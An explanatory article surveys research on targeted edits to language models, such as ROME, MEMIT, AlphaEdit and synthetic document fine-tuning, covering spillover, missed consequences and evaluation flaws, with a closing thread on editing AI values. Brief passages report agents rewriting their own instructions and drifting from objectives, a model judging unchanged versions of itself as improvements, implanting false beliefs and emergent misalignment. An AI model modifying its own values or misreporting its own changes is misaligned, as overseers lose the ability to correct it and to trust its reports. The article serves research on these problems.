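# Side effects of targeted edits to AI models, and what they imply for changing an AI's values

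## What is a targeted edit, and what counts as a side effect?

A targeted edit is a change to an AI model intended to alter one fact, behaviour or value while leaving the rest of the model as it was. Most research on such edits concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers edit these models to correct errors, replace outdated information or change how a model behaves, because training a new model costs far more. Edits rarely work exactly as intended. Some changes that should follow from an edit don't happen, and other things change unintentionally.

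A common example in this research is an edit that changes the mother tongue of the French film actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. It comes from CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 records built around deliberately false statements, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the full record, which includes the edit, two rewordings, such as "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language", and ten prompts about other French speakers, among them Léon Blum, Montesquieu and François Bayrou.

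After a good edit, the model should answer "English" to the rewordings too. It should classify the statement "Darrieux's mother tongue is English" as true, and it should give English as the mother tongue of the lead actress in *The Earrings of Madame de…*, since that is Darrieux. It should still give French as the mother tongue of Blum, Montesquieu and Bayrou and as the language of France, and it should still identify Darrieux as an actress. It is less clear whether her birthplace should change.

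### Five ways to make the edit

A model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for each new text. Every layer of the network takes a list of numbers for each token, adds to those numbers and passes the result on. Activations last only as long as the computation. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. An algorithm makes small changes to the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce text like the examples.

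The lightest kind of edit puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that makes the Darrieux edit this way. The prompt lists invented facts about other people, each with a question and its answer. Some of the questions ask about someone the invented fact doesn't mention, and the answer gives that person's language unchanged. The new fact about Darrieux comes last. Deleting the text undoes the edit. The edit is fairly weak even while the text is there. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that, when challenged, models abandon false facts given in the prompt more easily than those trained into them.

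Activation steering adds a fixed direction v to the activations h at a chosen layer while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to find v, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to take the difference between the average activations on two contrasting groups of examples. The weights don't change, so turning steering off restores the original model exactly.

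Locate-then-edit methods rewrite only a few of the model's weights. Meng and colleagues first scrambled the subject's name in the input so that the model lost the fact, then restored single activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. The decisive activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. Their method rewrites one weight matrix there so that "Darrieux" leads to "English". The change is small but permanent, and the model uses the altered matrix on every text it processes afterward.

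In fine-tuning on examples, the developer trains the model on text it should produce. The text can be sentences that state the new fact, as in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), or conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants. Fine-tuning also changes the weights permanently. Unless the developer restricts the training to certain layers, any weight may change, and nobody specifies which.

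Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on documents instead of the examples. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model then wrote academic papers, news articles and textbook passages that take the fact for granted, and the researchers trained on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Here too the permanent change spreads through the weights. The researchers included the web pages and put a marker at the start of each document because without them the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. The method's attraction is belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training.

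Companies already use the last two methods on values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on documents about the model's "constitution" (a statement of the character and values Anthropic wants it to have), on stories in which AIs behave admirably, and on example conversations. They found that documents teach the content of the constitution better than conversations, which mostly teach a model how to use what it knows.

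### Success, missed consequences and spillover

Researchers usually judge an edit by three criteria. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the original prompt, generalization is whether it carries over to rewordings and consequences, and locality, or specificity, is whether unrelated behaviour stays the same. Meng and colleagues score these by comparing probabilities. The edited model passes on efficacy if it makes "English" more probable than "French" on the original prompt, and on generalization if it does the same on the rewordings. It passes on specificity if "French" remains the more probable answer for Blum and the other neighbours.

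*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* describes these metrics as competing, and results from Meng and colleagues support this. When they fine-tuned a layer of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, the edit succeeded in every case and carried over to 88% of rewordings, but the model preferred the right answer for only 40% of neighbours, down from 78% before the edit. When they capped how far any weight could move, the neighbour figure recovered to 70%, but the rewording figure fell to 49%.

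In this report, a missed consequence is something that should have changed with an edit but did not, and spillover is a change the edit should not have caused. A single edit can produce both. Meng and colleagues used MEND, a method in which a second network predicts the weight changes, to make the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine. On one prompt, the edited model's output still described Curie discovering the neutron with a fellow physicist (a missed consequence). On another, its output placed Robert Millikan, a physicist the edit never mentioned, in medicine (spillover).

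Rewordings are an easy test of what should change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that an edit also has to reach the facts that follow from it. If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, then his league and his country of residence change as well. They check six things, and their example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother:

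- Logical implications hold, so Prince is now the brother's sibling too.
- A question about the professions of Prince's siblings takes in the brother's profession.
- The brother appears among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- The edit also applies under the name Prince Roger Nelson.
- Prince's sister Tyka Nelson remains his sister.
- His mother stays the same.

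Some edits have far more consequences than others. Moving Rome to France, for example, would change which country the Colosseum is in, the language spoken in the city, and many other facts.

A test can also miss a failure because nobody thought to include the right question. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine locate-then-edit methods on a version of CounterFact, then added "not" to the prompts. An edited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the new answer to at least 95% of the plain prompts and to between 67% and 77% of the negated ones. In the Darrieux case, it would complete both "her mother language is" and "her mother language is not" with "English". An edit that only ties a name to a word in this way still scores as a success on the standard measures.

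The two definitions don't settle whether an English birthplace for Darrieux is a consequence of the edit or spillover from it. In *SWEA* (2024), the model placed her birth in Oxford after one editing method, in London after another, and in France after a third. In *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), the edited model described a London-born British actress who made her stage debut at the age of six. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American or both Canadian, and the new fact doesn't determine which. Similarly, an English-speaking Darrieux might have grown up in London, or in France with English parents, and the edit gives no context for choosing between them. The stage debut is spillover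 on any reading. On a strict reading, only what the new fact forces counts as a consequence, so the London birthplace is spillover too.

There is no ready list of which behaviours are related, so Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested behaviours against one another. They steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so simply disturbing the network does not explain the result. The effects were also asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards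 disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Much of the pattern reflects a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, so the raw count is somewhat less alarming than it looks, but about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed that trade-off.

### Why a value is harder to edit than a fact

A disposition of a model is a stable tendency to act or answer in a certain way across situations, such as caution or a habit of flattering the user. Philosophers use the word for properties like fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that a glass can be disposed to shatter when struck even if it never shatters. What people call a model's values and goals are also dispositions, and the word implies nothing about whether the model feels or wants anything.

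There is some evidence that models have such tendencies. *EigenBench* (2025) prompted five models with each of five personas and scored all 25 combinations on a measure of value alignment. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. So some differences between models persist across prompts, although the prompt affects the scores far more.

In the Darrieux example, a tester knows the right answer, but questions about values often have none. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had ten people choose between two courses of action in each of about 2,260 everyday dilemmas, and in some dilemmas the people split evenly. The researchers say that what a model ought to recommend in such cases remains an open question. Zare (2026) makes a related point in *Functional Emotion Without Character*,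 that an emotion can be appropriate to its situation but can't be accurate in the way a belief can. Similarly, how much candour or courage is right depends on the situation.

Asking the model about its values does not solve this problem. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often describe themselves as unimpulsive and then recommend impulsive actions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) reports the results of giving a standard personality questionnaire to 56 models. A habit of answering towards one end of the scale, whatever the question asked, accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. If a model's questionnaire answers change after an edit, the edit may therefore have changed its answering habit rather than its values.

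The other difficulty is that a value applies much more broadly than a fact. Locate-then-edit methods can make the Darrieux edit because they work at the last token of a subject's name, but honesty has no such token. Honesty also matters in nearly every situation a model might face, from giving medical advice to reporting that its own code failed, so a tester can't list the related cases that an edit should leave unchanged. Much of what would count as a side effect of editing a fact is the intended effect of editing a value.

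Experiments on cases between facts and values give similar results. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) tried to edit an expert's way of judging things into a model. The edits produced small, useful shifts, but often worked poorly when the expert's judgments were far from the model's own. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), models with edited opinions tended to return to their old ones when challenged, and fine-tuning disturbed their answers about other figures and issues. Edits to values can also miss consequences or spill over. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on ethical dilemmas built like those in their test, and its behaviour on the test improved, but a broader audit showed no such gain, which is a missed consequence. Emergent misalignment is a form of spillover in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples brings out harmful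 behaviour on unrelated questions.

### When the system makes the edit itself

Self-modification is when a system changes what governs its later behaviour: its weights, its standing instructions, its memory or the training of its successor. The definition is broad because few systems today rewrite their own weights, while many write to a memory file or revise their own instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists an agent's changes to its own system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any task) as one way it can drift from its original objective. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) let coding agents update a written statement of their values in every round of work. Undoing one change can leave another in place. An experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), for example, restored an agent's original self-description but kept the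 memory it had built up under an edited one.

Nearly all the controlled evidence on side effects comes from edits that developers made. It is relevant to self-modification because a fine-tuning run changes the same weights whether an engineer or an agent starts it, and a line in the system prompt has the same effect whoever wrote it. But in self-modification, the model chooses the change and decides whether it worked, which can add errors. In one 101-round run in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o kept adopting changes to itself as improvements, but a blind judge could not tell the new version from the old at any of the 20 steps sampled.

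The two kinds of edit are already hard to tell apart. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 draft and rewrite conversations about ethical dilemmas, then trained the same model on them.

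## What does editing one fact do to the rest of the model?

A locate-then-edit method changes a model's stored fact about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue by rewriting a matrix that the model applies to every token it reads. The model uses the same matrix to recall other facts, so the edit can change those too.

### How ROME writes a fact into a layer

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately using two weight matrices. The first matrix turns the token's activations into a long list of numbers, k. The second, W, turns k into another list, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the activations. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table in which k is the key (roughly, "Danielle Darrieux") and v is the value (the information retrieved about her). All the entries share the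 same numbers in W, whereas an ordinary table stores each entry separately.

Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, the test described earlier that scrambles the subject's name and then restores single activations. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, scrambling the name with random noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, on the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward outputs at that token contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6, so they edit a feed-forward matrix in a middle layer.

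The edit then takes three steps:

1. Find the key, k∗. The model reads 50 short random texts that each end in the subject's name, and the researchers average the keys that the layer computes at the last token.
2. Find the value, v∗. An optimiser searches for the layer output that makes the model answer "English". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that she remains an actress.
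3. Change W so that k∗ now leads to v∗:

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

Here W′ is the edited matrix, and v∗ − Wk∗ is the intended shift from the layer's original output to the one the developer wants. C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys collected from Wikipedia text, so it records which directions keys usually point in, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a row times a column is a single number. Multiplying W′ by k∗ cancels the fraction and leaves v∗. Of all the matrices that do this, W′ changes the outputs for the Wikipedia keys least, measured by the sum of squared changes.

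### Why other facts move

Now take a different key, k′, such as the one for Léon Blum. Subtracting the old output from the new one gives

W′k′ − Wk′ = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Because the fraction is a single number, every other key moves along the same line as Darrieux's, by an amount that depends on how much it overlaps with hers. A key does not move only if k∗ᵀC⁻¹k′ is exactly zero.

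Suppose each key has just two numbers, with k∗ = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.6, 0.8), and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out. The numerator is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and the denominator is 1, so k′ receives 60% of the shift meant for k∗. The key (0, 1), which is at right angles to k∗, receives none of it.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so two random keys would hardly overlap. But facts about the same person have almost the same key. A language model reads from left to right, so in "Danielle Darrieux was born in" it computes the key at the end of her name, before it reaches "born". The model uses that one lookup to recall her language, birthplace and profession, so the edit shifts the result for all three. This may be why some of the edits described earlier also changed her birthplace to England.

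### What AlphaEdit protects

ROME only discourages changes to other facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule them out for a chosen set. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀ and find the directions that these keys don't use, called the null space. In practice they compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are its independent directions, and keep those with eigenvalues near zero. From these they build a projection matrix P with PK₀ = 0. They then add ΔP to W in place of an unrestricted update Δ, and for the sampled keys

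(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's outputs for those facts stay the same however large the edit is. The same holds for any key that is a weighted sum of sampled ones. For all other keys the proof promises nothing, because ΔPk′ can be any size.

Protecting one key can increase the edit's effect on another. The table continues the two-number example and shows how far each key moves, as a percentage of the intended shift. In the second row, the Wikipedia sample behind C contains nine extra copies of k′. In the third row, which leaves out AlphaEdit's regularisation terms, the projection protects k′ completely.

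| Edit | (1, 0), the target | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME with C = I | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| ROME with nine extra copies of k′ | 100% | 9% | −64% |
| Projection that protects k′ | 100% | 0% | −75% |

With only two dimensions, there is no other direction for the effect to take. A real layer has many more dimensions, but the protection is less exact than in the proof. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.01 as zero. A stricter cutoff would protect more but leave fewer directions in which to write new facts.

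AlphaEdit reduces spillover compared with MEMIT, ROME's successor, but doesn't eliminate it. MEMIT makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers, balancing errors on the new facts against changes to a sample of old ones. Before any edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the right answer for 89.5% of CounterFact's neighbouring facts. After 2,000 edits, that fell to 51.6% with MEMIT and 67.9% with AlphaEdit.

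Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether editing and protection conflict. They added a penalty to ROME for any overlap between the edit and the activations of just five randomly chosen entities. ROME normally needs about 25 optimisation steps. It needed more as they raised the penalty's weight, and above a weight of 0.05 it failed to finish within 1,000 steps. They also found that the space AlphaEdit protects had fewer than 20 of the layer's more than 10,000 dimensions.

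### Does the edit change the place where the fact is stored?

Locate-then-edit is based on the assumption that a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already knew. They traced each fact and edited it at nine different layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts traced to layers well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but the edits still worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

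The researchers then tried versions of the editing task that were closer to what tracing measures. In one, the edit had to restore the true answer after noise had scrambled the subject. Tracing predicted success to some extent in this version, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

ROME remains effective despite this result. At layer 6, it achieved 99% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability. But the result removes a reason to expect its edits to be precise. If tracing doesn't show where an edit will work, a developer can't assume that the edit replaces the stored fact, or that the weights it changes store little else.

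A successful edit doesn't show where something is stored either. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, so their result is relevant to dispositions as well as facts. They picked 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up its attention layers) whose activations let simple classifiers tell true answers from false ones. Steering those 16 heads made the model's answers more truthful, while steering randomly chosen heads in the same way often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the 16 heads.

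But the steering method may have suited those heads because it relied on the same activation statistics used to select them. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set. The random heads now did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. When they edited one head at a time, five of 24 randomly sampled heads worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and the classifiers had not singled out any of those five.

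### Which other facts change

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts about 200 entities and 50 relations. Because they had written all the facts, they could check each one after a ROME edit. The models gave the same answers as before for at least 99% of facts with the same relation but a different subject, but for only 17% to 57% of other facts about the edited subject, depending on the model. This pattern is expected because facts about the same subject share a key.

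A shift in the layer's output doesn't always change the model's answer, though. In one of the deepest models, the edit moved the outputs for facts about other subjects nearly as far as the outputs for facts about the edited subject (4.7 against 5.9 on the researchers' measure), but almost all the answers about other subjects stayed the same.

Editing well-connected subjects caused the most damage. In models trained on a network where a few entities have many links, as in real-world knowledge, the correlation between a subject's number of links and the accuracy lost after editing it was 0.82 to 0.94. Where links were spread evenly, it was only about 0.3. Among facts about the edited subject, those whose relation resembled the edited one were more likely to change. These results come from small models with one-token names and a single editing method, so the percentages may not carry over to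 large models. The results still raise a doubt about the usual specificity test. CounterFact's neighbours, such as Blum and Montesquieu for Darrieux, share the edited fact's relation but not its subject, and in this study facts of that kind were the least likely to change.

Gu and colleagues give an example of what such a test can miss in a real model. They edited a Llama model to say that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams, and the edit scored perfectly on both success and locality. Before the edit, the model correctly answered that Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, it said Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors.

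Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict which facts an edit will reach. They compare gradients. The gradient of a fact lists, for every weight in the model, how much the probability of the right answer would rise if that weight rose slightly. For two facts x and y, each a question q with an answer a, their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

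GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ|qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ|qᵧ))

As in the spillover calculation, if an edit moves the weights a small step η along the gradient of x, the probability of y changes by about η times the dot product of the gradients of x and y. This is true of any small step along a gradient, so it also applies to fine-tuning.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edited with ROME and MEMIT, the measure had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well an edit carried over to the facts that should follow from it. It also helps explain some failures. Edited models often ignore the word "not", and for an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the gradients of the fact and its negation were very similar. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited models tended to answer "Syria" instead of Arabic, the correct answer after the edit, and "Syria" had the closer gradient. In Baichuan, a Chinese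 and English model, edits in one language carried over poorly to the other, and the gradients had almost nothing in common.

Edits therefore seem to spread according to how the model stores facts, whether or not the facts are logically connected. The evidence is stronger for missed consequences than for spillover, because Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation with gradient similarity for facts that should have stayed the same. They also didn't test whether making two gradients more similar would make an edit spread further.

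### How an edit can distort what surrounds it

So far the damage has been to individual facts. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied the structure that connects them. Language models often represent related things in an orderly shape. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the representations of the twelve months form a ring. The researchers trained a two-layer model on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in three different circular orders, such as which entity is two places clockwise from another. The model's representations also formed rings, and the model could answer questions about combinations of relations it had never seen in training.

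The researchers then edited single facts and measured how far the arrangement moved:

R = ‖D∗ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

D₀ is a table of the distances between every pair of entities in the model's internal space before the edit, D∗ is the same table after the edit, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is zero if all the distances stay the same. Across a set of edited models, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much accuracy the models lost.

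The damage grew with the distance between the old answer and the new one. Moving an answer one place along the ring lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while moving it two places lowered it by about 67. Even correcting a fact the model had learned wrongly lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average, including on circular orders unrelated to the edit. The researchers call this shattering because in the worst cases the ring disappears.

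These losses come from a tiny network, and the effect in a real model was milder. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false facts about the calendar into Llama 3 8B, such as that the month eight months after January is August. They repeated this with answers two and three months off. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring of months deformed and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test, but the decline was gradual.

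### What thousands of edits do

Facts keep changing, so a developer who relies on editing would have to edit repeatedly. The early methods couldn't support this. In Fang and colleagues' 2024 tests, after 2,000 ROME edits, Llama 3 preferred the new answer for 64% of the edited facts and the right answer for 49% of the neighbouring facts. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%.

This is partly because errors compound, as each new edit starts from the activations of a model that earlier edits have changed. Gu and colleagues found that the vectors MEMIT uses to build its updates kept growing as edits accumulated, far beyond the normal size of the model's activations.

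Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived upper bounds on the size of the edited matrix after t edits. The bound grows in proportion to t for methods that ignore earlier edits, such as ROME, but only with the logarithm of t for methods that penalise interference with earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit. For their own method, the bound doesn't grow with t. This method computes each key and each intended shift from the original weights and keeps a running total of the keys edited so far. After every edit, the matrix is the same as if the developer had made all the edits together in one calculation. This match is exact when the edits are to a single layer, or to several layers that the method treats independently. The bounds assume that keys and shifts stay a reasonable size, which stops being true when a model is close to collapse.

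Liu and colleagues then made 10,000 edits one at a time. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000. With the new method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of its CounterFact edits after all 10,000. Between the first 1,000 edits and the last, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%, and its sentiment-classification score fell from 83.0% to 81.5%. Its CounterFact locality score, which covers neighbouring facts, was only 11.3 after 1,000 edits and fell to 8.8. A strict scoring rule can give even an unedited model a low score, so the low level alone doesn't prove damage. But the locality score fell by more than a fifth, a much larger proportional decline than on MMLU.

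Other recent methods also hold up over long runs. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied editors that keep a running average of the gradients from all earlier edits and use it to rescale each new gradient. Two of these editors stayed stable over 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, but performance collapsed when the researchers removed the rescaling. Early edits even helped later ones, as the second half of the sequence worked better when it followed the first half than when the researchers skipped the first half. Their explanation is that more edits give a better estimate of the typical gradient, which keeps updates small and nearly at right angles to one another. The key that didn't move in the two-number example was also at right angles.

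*EngramEdit* (2026) changes stored entries for particular short sequences of words, and penalises large changes to entries that the model uses often. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though its score for recognising paraphrases fell further. Edits that insert free text instead of a single short answer do more damage to a model. In *ManiEdit* (2026), two rival methods reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on three language tasks to near zero after 100 such edits, while the paper's own method kept it close to its original level after 500.

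The methods that fail can also damage safety behaviour. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of AlphaEdit's published editing scores at 2,000 edits, then extended the test to 10,000. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits but had dropped by the 5,000th. At 10,000, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, although GPT-J partly recovered for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. AlphaEdit also worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, where only 45% of edits succeeded, perhaps because that model rescales the edited layer's output, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't allow for.

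They also ran XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B's score held until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply, although none of the edits was meant to change when the model refuses. The score combines both kinds of request, so it doesn't show whether the model had become too permissive or too cautious. Some of the fall may have nothing to do with safety, because the edited models often produced incoherent text, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this. Liu and colleagues' method held up on four general benchmarks, but these test sentiment, knowledge, grammar and inference, not refusals.

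## Does a model draw the consequences of an edited fact?

An edit can leave the rest of a model intact and still fail if it changes little more than one answer. For example, an edited model might give Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English but still answer every related question as though it were French.

### What the early methods missed

Cohen and colleagues use the term ripple effects for the further changes an edit requires. Their 2023 benchmark, RippleEdits, applies the six checks described earlier for Prince's new brother to 4,000 edits. Half of these add facts that had only recently entered Wikidata, a public database. The other half give a real subject a false answer, such as London as the capital of France. Every question is within two steps of the edit's subject or its answer. The researchers also made the test easier by counting only edits that had worked on the original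 prompt and only questions about facts the model had known before the edit.

The editing methods of the time, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, still averaged only 38% to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of edits. The table shows their results on GPT-2 XL for four of the six checks.

| What should hold after the edit | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implications follow | Prince is now his new brother's sibling | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
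| The edit combines with facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| The edit is reachable from another starting point | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | Prince's mother | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The models answered at least 86.8% of questions correctly in every setting when the questions used another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson. The remaining check, whether Prince keeps his other siblings, averaged fewer than one question per edit, so its scores mean little.

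After edits to GPT-J with ROME, the model's accuracy on logical implications was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update.

When an edited model failed, it usually didn't repeat the old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, an early Meta model. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, wrote something evasive such as "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. So the edit often disrupted the related fact without replacing it with the right one.

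The method that did best was much simpler: it left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". It beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and by 29 points on LLaMA. The models could therefore work out many of the consequences of a fact given in the prompt, but they were much worse at this when the fact was edited into a weight matrix.

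### Why reported success was too high

Published scores for the edited facts themselves were far better, usually around 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this to how researchers marked the answers.

In one of their test items, the edit is meant to make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when someone asks whom Grete Stern married. Under a common procedure called teacher forcing, the model predicts the first word, and the tester then supplies "Horacio", whatever the model predicted, and checks whether it predicts "Coppola" next. A model that would have started with the wrong name still gets credit for the surname. The tester also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, so nothing the model would have added counts against it.

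Yang and colleagues made the test more realistic one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the usual procedure) | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
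| A second model marks the whole answer right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Supplying the correct preceding words had added 8 to 14 points, and cutting the answer short had added about 17 to 23. When the edited models had to stop by themselves, they often kept writing. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Others followed the right answer with something false or irrelevant. Part of the fall therefore comes from models that could produce the new answer but couldn't stop after it.

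Across six methods and three models, average success fell from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 38.9% on a new set of everyday questions that the models originally got wrong. Results varied widely. On CounterFact, ROME still scored 87.7% with Llama 3 8B, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, fell from 100% to 0.8%. After 1,000 edits made one after another, the average across methods dropped to about 10%.

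### An association between a name and a word

Even the realistic test has a weakness, because the right answer always contains the word that the edit inserted. A model could pass by producing "English" whenever it reads "Darrieux". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues checked for this by adding "not" to the query, as described earlier, and also to the edit. This gives four combinations:

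- The edit states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and the query is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is".
- The edit is the same, but the query ends in "is not".
- The edit states that her mother tongue is not English, and the query ends in "is not".
- The edit is the negative one, but the query ends in "is".

"English" is a correct completion if the edit and the query both contain "not" or neither does, and wrong otherwise. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the edited word on four standard test sets after being edited with MEMIT.

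| Test set | Both positive | Positive edit, negative query | Both negative | Negative edit, positive query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

The last column shows that after an edit stating that a person's mother tongue is not English, the model usually completes the plain sentence with "English". Someone who had learned either fact would treat the two edits as opposites. A model that answers "English" in all four cases has learned only to associate the name with the word.

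This is likely because, as described earlier, the model does its lookup at the end of the name, before it reads "is" or "is not". The word "not" also makes little difference to the choice of value to insert, because the method only searches for a value that makes "English" come next.

The failure isn't universal. On Wiki-CounterFact, the model rarely gave the edited word when the edit was positive and the query was negative. The published tables also cover only edited models, so they don't show how often the same model mishandles "not" with facts from its ordinary training. Some of the errors may come from the model's general difficulty with negation rather than from the edit.

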